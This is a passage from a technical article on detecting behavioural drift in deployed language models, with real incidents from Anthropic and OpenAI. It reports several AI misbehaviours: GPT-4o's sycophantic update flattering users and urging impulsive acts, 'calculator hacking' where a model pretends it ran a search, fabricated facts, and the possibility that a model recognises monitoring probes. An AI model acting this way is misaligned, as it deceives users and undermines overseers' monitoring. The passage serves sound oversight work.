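|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Yes | Yes |
| +0.2 | 0.5 | −0.6 to 1.0 | No | Yes |
| +1.0 | 2.0 | −2.3 to 4.3 | No | No |
| +5.0 | 1.0 | 3.4 to 6.6 | Yes | No |

Two rows show a change of +1.0. In the row with a standard error of 0.3, the change is real but too small to matter. When the standard error is 2.0, it is too early to tell whether the change matters, and more data should be collected. Only the last row justifies an alarm at this tolerance, because its whole interval is above 3.

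Showing equivalence takes a lot of data. If both versions of a model refuse 20% of independent requests, an evaluator needs about 3,000 responses from each to have an 80% chance of showing that their refusal rates are within 3 percentage points of each other. A margin of 1 point requires nine times as many.

The margin should come from what users would notice or care about, and researchers justify theirs in different ways. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) chose 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because that was about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) chose 5 points because the gap between its groups of models was 30 to 48 points. That margin is sensible for choosing between models, but a 5-point change in one deployed model could still matter a great deal. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*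 instead reports the smallest margin its data support, so readers can compare it with their own tolerance. For the first row of the table, that margin would be about 1.5 points.

Liu and Gandy extend equivalence testing from averages to whole distributions, using the maximum mean discrepancy as the distance. They found that a common approximation leads to a finding of equivalence too often when the margin is small. A version based on resampling controls the error rate but has less power. They also suggest setting the margin at the smallest difference the test can reliably detect. The margin then depends on the sample size, so a regulator with little data would accept large changes.

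Richter and colleagues' test assumes that the change is within the tolerance and raises an alarm only on strong evidence that it isn't, so the absence of an alarm doesn't show that the models are equivalent. The test suits a developer who doesn't want to investigate every small change. A regulator who wants strong evidence that a deployed model still behaves like the certified one should ask for an equivalence test, which assumes that the change exceeds the tolerance unless the data strongly indicate otherwise.

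### Fixed and moving baselines

A monitor can compare new responses with a fixed baseline, such as responses from the day of certification, or with a moving one, such as responses from the past four weeks. Suppose a model refuses 5% of requests, the rate rises by 0.1 percentage points every week, and the alarm threshold is a rise of 1 point. Each week's rate is only 0.25 points above the average of the previous four weeks, so a monitor with the moving baseline never raises an alarm, even though the model refuses about twice as many requests after a year. A monitor with the fixed baseline raises an alarm after ten weeks, when the total rise reaches 1 point.

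A moving baseline also limits the time available to detect a sudden change. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, prove that if the baseline covers the last w measurements, a lasting shift can raise the alarm rate only during the first w measurements after it, after which the baseline contains only shifted data. A longer window allows more time to detect the shift, but *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) notes that large windows may miss rapid changes, while small ones may miss gradual changes.

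Fixed baselines have the opposite problem. Helm and colleagues simulated a group of AI agents that kept learning new facts from one another, and a monitor with a fixed baseline repeatedly raised alarms about this ordinary learning. Such a monitor would likewise keep reporting a known change after a deliberate update to a deployed model.

It therefore makes sense to use both. The moving baseline helps date a sudden change, and the fixed one measures the total distance from an agreed starting point. After reviewing and accepting an update, people can add a new fixed baseline, but they should keep the old one too. Otherwise, a series of small accepted changes could add up to a large one that nobody reviewed.

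Even a fixed baseline can become outdated as evidence about the current model. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had models make investment decisions about startups that differed only in the founder's gender, origin and university. Of the four models audited in September 2025, three were no longer available in the same way a year later. The fourth had the same name and still favored founders from elite universities, but their advantage had shrunk to about four-fifths of its original size. Facchini argues that audits should be repeated when the model changes, rather than on a fixed schedule. New York City, for example, accepts an audit of a hiring tool as evidence for up to a year. But providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, and gave less notice than promised in both cases Facchini could check. Users who want to re-audit after every change therefore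 need to monitor the model themselves.

### Many metrics at once

A team that tracks 20 independent metrics at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, even if it tests each metric only once. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of metrics. In a betting test, this raises the threshold from 20 to 400. At 5% growth per step, reaching 400 takes 123 steps instead of 62, so monitoring 20 times as many metrics only doubles the delay.

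Alternatively, the team can average the wealth of all 20 bettors and raise an alarm when the average reaches 20. This is never slower, because a single bettor with 400 is enough to bring the average to 20. But the alarm then means only that at least one metric has changed.

Combining the data themselves before testing is riskier. Li simulated a mild drop in quality that affected only one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the drop, even with an expensive judge grading 30% of the responses, whereas separate monitors for each topic detected it with the same budget. Richter and colleagues' test can take several behavior scores at once, but it applies a single tolerance to all the scores. For separate tolerances, they suggest running parallel tests with a Bonferroni correction.

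### What to check after an alarm

The responses that triggered an alarm tend to exaggerate the change. If the true change is an increase of 2 points and the standard error is also 2 points, only a measured increase of at least 3.9 points will be significant, so any increase that triggers an alarm will be measured at nearly twice its true size or more. The first step is therefore to collect fresh responses to the same prompts and estimate the change again. Before attributing the change to the model, one should also confirm that the scorer, the embedding model and the request settings are the same as before.

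*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) lists what an operator needs to know after detecting a change: when it happened, how severe it is, which part of the data it affects, and what exactly is different. For a language model, stored responses from before the alarm help date the change, and comparing groups of prompts shows where it is concentrated. Reading old and new responses side by side is often the quickest way to find out what is different.

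A measured difference may have a cause other than a new model. Chauvin and colleagues list new versions of GPU software, a different choice of GPU, compiler optimizations, and routing errors that send requests to misconfigured servers. To look for the cause, a customer can check the provider's changelog for a matching entry, ask the provider, and run the same prompts through another provider of the same model.

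The next step depends on how severe the change is. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, mentions recalibration, switching to a fallback, an audit, human review and suspending a feature. Xie also warns that after a real change, earlier guarantees about the system may no longer hold. For example, the team measured the noise floor and the judge's error rates on the old model's responses, so it has to measure them again before relying on the monitor.

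## What does a single drift score hide?

A drift score reduces two collections of responses to one number, so very different changes can get the same score. Suppose a model gives the right dose in 80% of its answers about a medicine. One update raises that share to 90%, and another lowers it to 70%. If the score only distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, both updates are at a total variation distance of 0.1 from the baseline, even though the second endangers patients. The two updates are 0.2 apart, but if the provider replaced the better one with the worse one, a chart of the distance from the baseline would stay flat.

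Distances lose the direction of a change because they are never negative. A signed difference, such as +10 or −10 percentage points, keeps the direction, but signed differences can cancel when one averages them. The table shows an invented update that makes a model more cautious about medicine and less cautious about code:

| Refusal rate | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical prompts | 10% | 20% | +10 points |
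| Coding prompts | 20% | 10% | −10 points |
| All prompts, half of each kind | 15% | 15% | 0 |

A larger sample wouldn't help, because the true change in the average is zero. Within each topic, 200 responses from each version would be enough to put the change almost three standard errors from zero. The overall result also depends on the topics having equal shares of the prompts. If medical prompts made up 30% of the workload, the overall rate would fall from 17% to 13%, and the model would seem to have become less cautious.

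Measuring a distance for each prompt or topic and then averaging the distances avoids cancellation. Leshin and colleagues' monitor does something similar by summing energy distances across prompts. In this example the average distance would be 0.1, which would show the change but again not its direction.

### Rare and diluted changes

Some updates change the responses to very few prompts. If an update affects 1 prompt in 1,000, the chance that 500 randomly chosen probes include none of the affected prompts is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. A 95% chance of including at least one requires about 3,000 probes. Even then, one odd response in 3,000 moves an average rate by only 0.03 percentage points, so somebody has to notice the response itself.

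Drawing new prompts each day improves these odds, but repeating the same 500 probes doesn't. However, new prompts have no baseline responses to compare with unless the old model is still available to answer them.

A rare change can still reach many people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025. If each had sent one message a week, a fault on 1 prompt in 1,000 would have produced 500,000 faulty responses a week.

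Other faults strike a random share of requests, whatever the prompt. This happens when one of a provider's many servers is faulty, for instance. If P is the baseline's output distribution, F the distribution of faulty responses and q the share of requests that get one, users receive a mixture, (1 − q)P + qF. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the baseline and this mixture is

MMD(P, (1 − q)P + qF) = q² × MMD(P, F)

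The square appears because the MMD, as defined earlier, is a squared distance between two averages. Replacing a fraction q of the responses moves their average a fraction q of the way from P's average to F's, so the MMD is q² times what it would be if all the responses were replaced. Energy distance also scales with q².

| Share of faulty requests (q) | MMD, compared with a fault in every request | Responses needed for about the same power |
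|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1× |
| 50% | 25% | 4× |
| 16% | 2.6% | 39× |
| 0.8% | 0.0064% | 15,625× |

Switching to a measure without a square wouldn't change the last column, because the difference between two average scores shrinks in proportion to q, while its random error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. Looking for individual faulty responses is more effective, if they are recognizable. For example, a program that searches English answers for Chinese characters has a 95% chance of finding at least one answer with them among 373, even if only 0.8% of answers contain them.

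### Anthropic's serving faults in 2025

The shares of 16% and 0.8% come from a real incident. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) is Anthropic's account of three faults that overlapped in August and early September 2025. On August 5, Anthropic's system began mistakenly sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming version with a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can process at once). On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread requests across its servers sharply increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.

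The other two faults began on August 25 and 26. A misconfiguration on some of Anthropic's Google-designed chips occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers. A change to the token-selection code also exposed a bug in the compiler, which translates code for those chips. The bug sometimes caused the software to drop the most likely token, and the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next.

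Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics at the time didn't capture the problems that users reported. McAllister gives several reasons. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a score for the final answer can stay the same. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict one another. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routing change.

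The share of requests also gives a poor idea of who was affected. About 30% of Claude Code's users had at least one message go to the wrong server. Later messages in the same conversation tended to go there too, so some users probably got a series of bad responses. On Amazon's cloud service the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests never exceeded 0.18%, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004%. An auditor who tested Sonnet 4 only through Google would have had almost no chance of detecting the fault.

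*FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalog of faults in systems that serve language models, calls such failures silent because the server reports success and passes every health check even though the response is bad. It argues that records of past faults contain too few silent ones, because standard monitoring is built to find crashes and error messages. In this case, users did much of the detecting. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, credits detailed community reports with helping to isolate the bugs.

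Afterward, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones and promised to run them continuously on the servers that customers use. Running them there matters more for the routing fault, because an evaluation that bypasses the production routing can't detect an error in it, however large the sample. Anthropic also added a test for unexpected characters. Unit tests (small automatic checks of individual pieces of code) may be a better defense against a compiler bug than improved evaluations, because they can check directly whether the software keeps the most likely token instead of looking for the effect in finished responses. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a programmer, Mike Hearn, who was surprised by the apparent lack of unit tests.

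### Claude Code in 2026

The three changes that caused the complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 had passed more checks. The table is based on Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

| Change | In effect | Checks before release | Why the problem got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Evaluations found slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits | Anthropic thought the trade worthwhile, but many users didn't |
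| Old reasoning deleted from sessions idle for over an hour | March 26 to April 10 | Code reviews, automatic tests and use by staff | A bug deleted reasoning on every later turn, but only in those sessions |
| Instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | Several weeks of evaluations, with no drop | The evaluations were too narrow |

Each problem shows a different way that a single score loses information. The evaluations measured the effect of lower reasoning effort, but when one quality drops and another improves, someone has to decide how much each matters before calling the overall change better or worse. The deletion bug was rare, since a test could trigger it only by leaving a session idle for an hour and then continuing it. Two unrelated internal experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week.

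Anthropic found the 3% drop from the instruction to write less only when it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. If one of ten equally weighted evaluations fell by 3% and the others didn't change, the average would fall by 0.3%, which is easy to mistake for noise.

Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. It promised longer trial periods and gradual releases for changes that might lower intelligence, and it wants more of its staff to use the same version as the public. User feedback also varies normally, and Anthropic at first found these complaints hard to distinguish from that variation.

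### OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o

OpenAI had much more information than a single drift score when it released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update still made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The rollout finished on April 25. Two days later, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on April 28 it began restoring the previous version.

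The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI had tested the model's safety and its performance in mathematics, coding and chat. It had also run an A/B test, giving the new model to a small group of users and comparing their ratings and behavior with those of other users. The evaluations generally looked good, and the people in the A/B test seemed to like the model. But some experienced staff who had spent time talking to it felt its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy, even though its published guidelines for model behavior discourage sycophancy. The company released the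 model based on the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

A drift score would probably not have prevented the release. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, all meant to change its responses, so a large distance from the previous version would have been expected. Unlike a drift score, the A/B test showed which version users preferred, but it favored the wrong one because people often prefer responses that agree with them. It also wasn't a very independent check, since its metrics included the same kind of thumbs ratings used in training.

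OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would treat behavior problems as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also planned an early trial that users could opt into. The sycophancy tests should catch the same fault if it returns, and the other measures give testers a better chance of stopping a fault that nobody has written a test for.

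### Composite indices

OpenAI's staff had to weigh measurements that disagreed, and they did so by judgment. A composite index does it by formula, by multiplying several scores by fixed weights and adding up the results. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose such an index for a model that repeatedly criticizes and revises its own work. They used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and let it revise its work for up to 20 cycles per task. Their Goal Drift Index compares the current response with the first one and has four components:

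| Component | Method | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Half the cosine distance between the embeddings of the two responses | 0.38 |
| Distributional | Wasserstein distance between baseline embeddings and recent ones | 0.29 |
| Structural | Average relative change in length, number of lines and similar features, each capped at 1 | 0.21 |
| Lexical | Jensen–Shannon divergence between token frequencies | 0.12 |

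The revisions stop if the index exceeds 0.44. If each component runs from 0 to 1, as the paper's formal analysis assumes, no component can reach that threshold alone, because the largest weight is 0.38. A completely new vocabulary would add 0.12 to the index. A response on an unrelated subject, whose embedding is at right angles to the original, would score 0.5 on the semantic component and so add 0.19. It would probably raise the other components too.

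The drift score also depends on how each component is calculated. The structural component divides each change by the old value, so a response that grows from 100 words to 200 scores 1 for length, while one that shrinks from 200 to 100 scores 0.5.

Two invented updates show how much a single drift score depends on the weights given to its components. Update A gives the same advice as before but in long bulleted lists. It scores 0.1 on the semantic component, 0.2 on the distributional, 0.9 on the structural and 0.8 on the lexical. Update B keeps the format but gives different advice, and scores 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2 on the same components, in that order.

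| Weights, in the same order | Update A (new format) | Update B (new advice) |
|---|---|---|
| SAHOO's: 0.38, 0.29, 0.21, 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Equal: 0.25 each | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Mostly meaning: 0.50, 0.40, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.47 |

The two updates tie with SAHOO's weights. Equal weights make the new format look worse, and the last set makes the new advice look worse. Each set of weights would normally have its own threshold, but changing the threshold wouldn't change which update ranks higher.

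Sahoo and colleagues chose the weights that best reproduced people's labels of which responses had drifted substantially. This is better than choosing weights by taste, but the labels still depend on what the labelers count as drift. The calibration also used only 54 observations, from 18 tasks with three cycles each. The researchers say the weights carry over to all three kinds of task and take this as a sign of generality, but their results use one set of weights throughout. Calibrating each kind of task separately and getting similar weights would be much better evidence.

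The paper also calls semantic drift the dominant contributor because it has the largest weight, but a component's contribution is its weight times its value. If the cosine similarity falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the semantic part of the index rises by only 0.038, whereas a complete change of format adds 0.21.

The results show what the index can miss. Besides the index, SAHOO checks explicit rules, such as a ban on making up facts.

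| Kind of task (63 of each) | Improvement in quality | Average index | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 18.3% | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 16.8% | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 3.8% | 0.354 | 170 |

Fabrications made up 91 of the 170 violations, and overconfident statements another 48. Yet the average index for truthfulness was far below the threshold and only 0.024 higher than for mathematics, while the standard deviation between tasks was about 0.12. Anyone who saw only the index would have thought all three kinds of task were fine. Sahoo and colleagues were right to check the rules separately, because then a low drift score can't make up for an invented fact.

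They also acknowledge that the index measures distance from the first model, whether or not that model behaved well. Correcting one of the first model's falsehoods therefore raises the index, just as introducing a new one does.

### The case for one number

A single score is still useful for triggering an alarm, which doesn't have to identify what changed. Chauvin and colleagues designed their test with border inputs to detect changes regardless of cause or size, which is part of why it is so cheap to run. But dilution can affect this kind of monitor too. Their daily check used 15 requests, and when 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, there is only an 11% chance that any of the 15 does. Even at 16%, only two or three of the 15 would, probably too few to push the average distance above the alarm threshold.

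A customer choosing among a dozen providers of the same model can also use a single score to rank them by distance from the published weights, then examine the closest few in more detail. However, distance predicts accuracy only moderately well.

The third reason is accountability, because a limit that a company or regulator sets in advance is hard to explain away afterward. When OpenAI decided whether to release the GPT-4o update, its measurements disagreed and it had no rule about which ones could block the release, so it was free to trust the favorable ones. More measurements would not necessarily have changed that. A fixed limit still has to apply to the right quantity, since a strict rule based on the A/B test would also have approved the update.

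One compromise is to use the largest change in any topic as the single score. In the refusal example, the largest change is 10 points, while the average is 0. With 20 topics and a Bonferroni correction, a topic's change must be about 3.0 standard errors from zero, instead of 1.96, to raise an alarm.

### Slices, profiles and examples

A slice is a subset of the responses, such as those on one topic or from one platform. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a strange habit of its models that showed the value of slices. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses rose by 175%, mostly in metaphors. No evaluation score had dropped, and OpenAI found the increase because users complained that the model was overfamiliar and a safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins asked for the word to be included in the investigation.

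An overall distance would hardly have changed. Suppose that 1 response in 10,000 mentioned goblins before (an invented rate). A 175% increase brings this to 2.75 in 10,000. If responses are sorted only by whether they mention goblins, the total variation distance between the old and new distributions is 0.000175.

The cause became clearer when OpenAI divided the responses by the personality users had chosen for ChatGPT. The "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent there as elsewhere. OpenAI then found that a reward meant to encourage this personality in training had favored responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets it examined. The mentions had also spread to responses without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5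 had already begun training and mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4.

Slices need their own sampling plan, because a random sample of 1,000 responses would contain only about 25 from a personality with a 2.5% share. A better plan is to collect a fixed number from each slice and weight the slices by their true shares to get the overall score. Sampling by slice can also help detect rare changes. Suppose a change affects 1 prompt in 1,000, all the affected prompts are medical, and medical prompts are 5% of the workload. Then 1 medical prompt in 50 is affected. The probability that 500 medical probes all miss the change is about 1 in 24,000, compared with 61% for 500 probes from the whole workload. But this requires knowing which slice to sample, and few people would think of making one for sessions that had been idle for an hour.

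A profile lists the signed change in each of several traits. The invented one below includes the refusal rates from the first table:

| Trait | Overall change | Largest changes by topic |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 0 points | +10 (medicine), −10 (coding) |
| Agreement with a user's false claim | +1 point | +9 (relationships) |
| Correct answers | +2 points | −3 (law) |
| Length | +4% | +30% (coding) |

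Each number should come with a confidence interval, and every version should be measured on the same traits. A developer's own rules are a good source of traits. If OpenAI had checked whether it had a test for each behavior its guidelines discourage, it would have noticed that it had none for sycophancy.

Averages within a slice can still hide severe cases, so a profile should include the number of responses past a severity threshold and show the worst ones. Readers also need randomly chosen pairs of old and new responses, because the worst responses alone make any model look bad. Reading examples helps catch mistakes in the counts too. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's training data for other creatures that had become verbal tics, it found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate.

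## Did the model change, or did the prompts?

Live responses can change even when the model doesn't, for example because students bring homework in September or a company adds a chatbot to its health app. The probability that a randomly chosen live response is y depends on both the workload π(x) and the output distribution P(y|x):

P(y) = Σ π(x) P(y|x), summed over all prompts x

A drift score computed from live responses alone can't show which of the two has moved. Suppose a model's behavior stays the same, but health prompts grow from 10% to 30% of the traffic:

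| | Share of traffic before | Share of traffic after | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 90% | 70% | 2% | 2% |
| Health | 10% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| All prompts | 100% | 100% | 3.8% | 7.4% |

The refusal rate nearly doubles. With 1,000 responses from each period, the rise is 3.5 standard errors from zero, and a larger sample would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. Embedding distances have the same problem. If all coding answers sat at one point and all health answers at another, a distance d away, this shift would give an energy distance of 0.08d. That is about 80 times the effect of the temperature change that took Leshin and colleagues' monitor 18 hours to detect.

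Real workloads do change this much. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compared earlier and later prompts in WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that people had with OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for free access. The comparison used MAUVE, on which 1 means identical. Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96 against each other, but prompts from different periods averaged 0.54, and the score fell as the gap in time grew. In the examples the researchers read, later prompts tended to be longer and to specify a format. Prompts from different places scored only 0.05, but language may explain part of that, since one of the examples from Paris is in French even though the researchers meant to keep only English prompts.

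An alarm caused by new prompts can be correct. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a test in which, starting at step 200, an unchanged Qwen model received questions it couldn't answer. One version of the monitor raised an alarm at about step 500 on average. An operator responsible for wrong answers needs that alarm, but it would mislead a customer who wants to know whether the provider has swapped the model.

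### Keeping the prompts the same

The surest remedy is to control the prompts, for example by using a fixed probe set. This approach assumes that the probes resemble what users ask and that the endpoint treats them like any other request. The second assumption may fail if the model recognizes the probes.

Replay sends a stored random sample of live prompts through both versions with the same settings and compares the responses in pairs. This requires permission to reuse people's conversations and access to the old version, or at least to its responses. It also assumes that the system prompt, tools and documents are the same in both runs. The result is the effect of the new model on the old workload, which would be zero in the refusal example.

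Random assignment sends each new live conversation to the old or the new version with equal probability. Both versions then start from the same workload, and nobody has to store or classify prompts. But both versions have to run at the same time. A customer can arrange this when choosing between two dated snapshots, but not if their endpoint changed last month and the old version is no longer available.

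### Replaying ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI uses replay to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5 models, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They cut each conversation after a randomly chosen user message and had the candidate model write the next response. A fixed GPT-5 judge checked the responses for 20 kinds of misbehavior.

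For GPT-5.4, the researchers could separate the effect of the prompts from other errors in the forecast. They replayed conversations through the model, first from the time of its predecessor, GPT-5.2, and later from GPT-5.4's own time. The two replays differ only in the prompts. Any difference between the second replay and GPT-5.4's live responses must come from the replay's imperfect reproduction of the live service.

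Most of the large errors came from imperfect imitation of the live service. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. With a perfect imitation, the largest error for any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same, although they were closer for eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half.

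A factor of 2.5 can still reverse a conclusion, and the paper's table of rates seems to contain such a case. In live traffic, disallowed sexual content rose from 53.0 cases per 100,000 responses with GPT-5.1 to 88.7 with GPT-5.2. In replays of conversations from GPT-5.1's time, the rate fell from 56.2 with GPT-5.1 to 37.8 with GPT-5.2. In replays of conversations from GPT-5.2's own time, GPT-5.2's rate was 100.3. If the replays were otherwise alike, GPT-5.2 produced less disallowed sexual content on the same prompts, but users' requests changed enough to raise the overall rate. A change in the system prompt or the replay software could also have contributed.

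Rates varied from week to week even when the model's name stayed the same, and for the median category this variation was larger than the change from one release to the next. Williams and colleagues caution that updates to the system prompt may explain some of it. A noise floor measured on fixed prompts does not include this variation, so comparing a week before a release with a week after it first requires checking how much two weeks within the same release differ.

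### Adjusting for a different mix

Often the only data available are logs from each period, and the two versions answered different prompts. Evaluators can then compare outputs within each topic, which also keeps opposite changes in different topics from canceling out. In the refusal example, the rates for coding and health are the same in both logs, so there is no sign that the model changed.

Weighting each topic's new rate by its old share gives a single standardized rate of 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. This equals the old rate, so the whole rise of 3.6 points came from the change in workload.

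Reweighting does the same with individual responses. If π₀ is the old workload and π₁ the new one, each new response gets the weight

w(x) = π₀(x)/π₁(x)

Each coding response counts 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 times, and each health response counts 0.1/0.3 = 0.33 times. Among 1,000 new responses, the 14 coding refusals count as 18 and the 60 health refusals count as 20, so the adjusted rate is again 38 in 1,000. If the prompts have no topic labels, the weights can come from a classifier trained to tell old prompts from new ones, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives a new prompt a 25% chance of being old, the response to that prompt gets a weight of 0.25/0.75, or one third. The classifier must not see the responses, or the weights will remove some of the change being measured.

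Large weights make the result noisy. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is 840 out of 1,000 in this example. If a topic had shrunk from half the traffic to 1%, each of its ten remaining responses would count 50 times, and the effective sample size would be only about 40. *Covariate Shift Corrected Conditional Randomization Test* (2024) reports that a test based on such weights can lose power because of this noise.

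Both adjustments assume that each topic contains the same mix of prompts in both periods. Suppose the model refuses 10% of general health questions and 40% of questions about doses. If dose questions grow from a third to half of the health prompts, the refusal rate for health rises from 20% to 25% with no change in the model. Narrower topics reduce this problem, but each contains fewer responses.

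### Prompts the baseline never saw

If nobody asked about law in the old period, π₀(x) is 0 for every legal prompt. The new model's responses to those prompts then get zero weight, so the adjusted rate would stay the same even if the model refused all the prompts. Weighting the old responses to match the new mix doesn't work either, because the weight π₁(x)/π₀(x) divides by zero for legal prompts. No formula can recover how the old model would have answered them, but if that model is still available, someone can run it on them now.

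This problem usually arises with free text, because long prompts rarely recur word for word. Any adjustment has to assume that the model treats similar prompts similarly, and someone has to decide which prompts count as similar.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, limit the comparison to inputs common in both periods. They designed the method for prediction models, but it can also be used for refusals. In one of their examples, a model trained in West Virginia to predict who has a job drops from 70% accuracy to 61% in Maryland. They define a shared workload proportional to π₀π₁/(π₀ + π₁), which is large only where both workloads are large, and go from the old period to the new one in three steps.

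Suppose the new traffic is 60% coding, 30% health and 10% law, and the model now refuses 2%, 25% and 50% of these prompts. The shared workload is then 83% coding, 17% health and no law:

| Workload | Responses | Refusal rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 3.8% | – |
| Shared | Old | 5.1% | +1.3 points |
| Shared | New | 6.0% | +0.9 points |
| New | New | 13.7% | +7.7 points |

Only the 0.9 points are evidence that the model changed, and even those could come from a different mix of health questions. The method attributes the last 7.7 points to the inputs, which can be misleading. If the old model would have refused only 10% of legal prompts, its refusal rate on the new traffic would have been 8.2%. The change in the model would then account for 5.5 of the 9.9 points, but we couldn't tell that from the logs.

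### Dividing a change between users and model

Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, treat a system as a set of mechanisms that can change separately. With the workload and the model as the two mechanisms, the KL divergence between new and old pairs of prompts and responses is an exact sum:

KL(new pairs‖old pairs) = KL(π₁‖π₀) + E KL(P₁(y|x)‖P₀(y|x)), with x drawn from π₁

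In a variant of the coding and health example, the model's refusal rate for health falls from 20% to 15%. If we record only the topic and whether the model refused, the change in workload contributes 0.154 to the drift score and the change in the model contributes 0.0025. More than 98% of the score therefore comes from the change in what users ask about.

The overall refusal rate doesn't split so neatly. It rises from 3.8% to 5.9%, although the model has become more willing to answer. The share of the rise that belongs to each mechanism depends on which one is switched first:

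| Order of the switch | Workload | Model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload, then model | +3.6 points | −1.5 points | +2.1 points |
| Model, then workload | +2.6 points | −0.5 points | +2.1 points |
| Average of both orders | +3.1 points | −1.0 points | +2.1 points |

Budhathoki and colleagues recommend the average over all possible orders, which game theorists call the Shapley value. This is a reasonable convention, but the other rows are more useful for practical questions. An operator who wants to know how the new model affects today's users should use −1.5, and a regulator who certified the model on the old workload should use −0.5. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) divides changes in a model's error in a similar way and notes that the two kinds of shift can compound each other.

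One can also test whether the responses changed at all, given the prompts. The null hypothesis is that P₀(y|x) = P₁(y|x), while the prompt distribution π may change. *A Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Test Using Conformal Prediction and Weighted Rank Sum* (2020) develops such a test. *Distance and Kernel-Based Measures for Global and Local Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Testing* (2022) points out that an ordinary two-sample test on pairs of prompts and responses is unsuitable because it also rejects when only the prompts have changed.

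*General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) turns the problem into testing whether the response helps predict which period it came from once the prompt is known. For text, one could train one classifier to predict the period from the prompt alone and another to predict it from the prompt and response together. If the second does better on held-out data, the model may have changed. But the first classifier has to be good. Responses usually repeat the subject of the prompt, so the second classifier may do better only because the response gives it more evidence of the subject.

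### When answers shape the next prompt

In a conversation, users react to what the model wrote. The probability of a conversation with two prompts and two responses is

π(x₁) × P(y₁|x₁) × π(x₂|x₁, y₁) × P(y₂|x₁, y₁, x₂)

A new model changes the first response, which changes the second prompt, so the workload is partly the model's own doing.

Hannah Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, gives an invented example in which this makes a better model look worse. An old and a new model each write usable emails for 90% of routine requests, but the old one succeeds on 30% of difficult requests and the new one on 70%. The new model's routine emails are more often excellent, which encourages users to try something harder. Ninety users of each model continue to a second round, in which 80 send the new model a difficult request, compared with 10 for the old one. The new model succeeds 72.2% of the time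 in that round and the old one 83.3%. Over both rounds, the new model averages 81.1% and the old one 86.65%.

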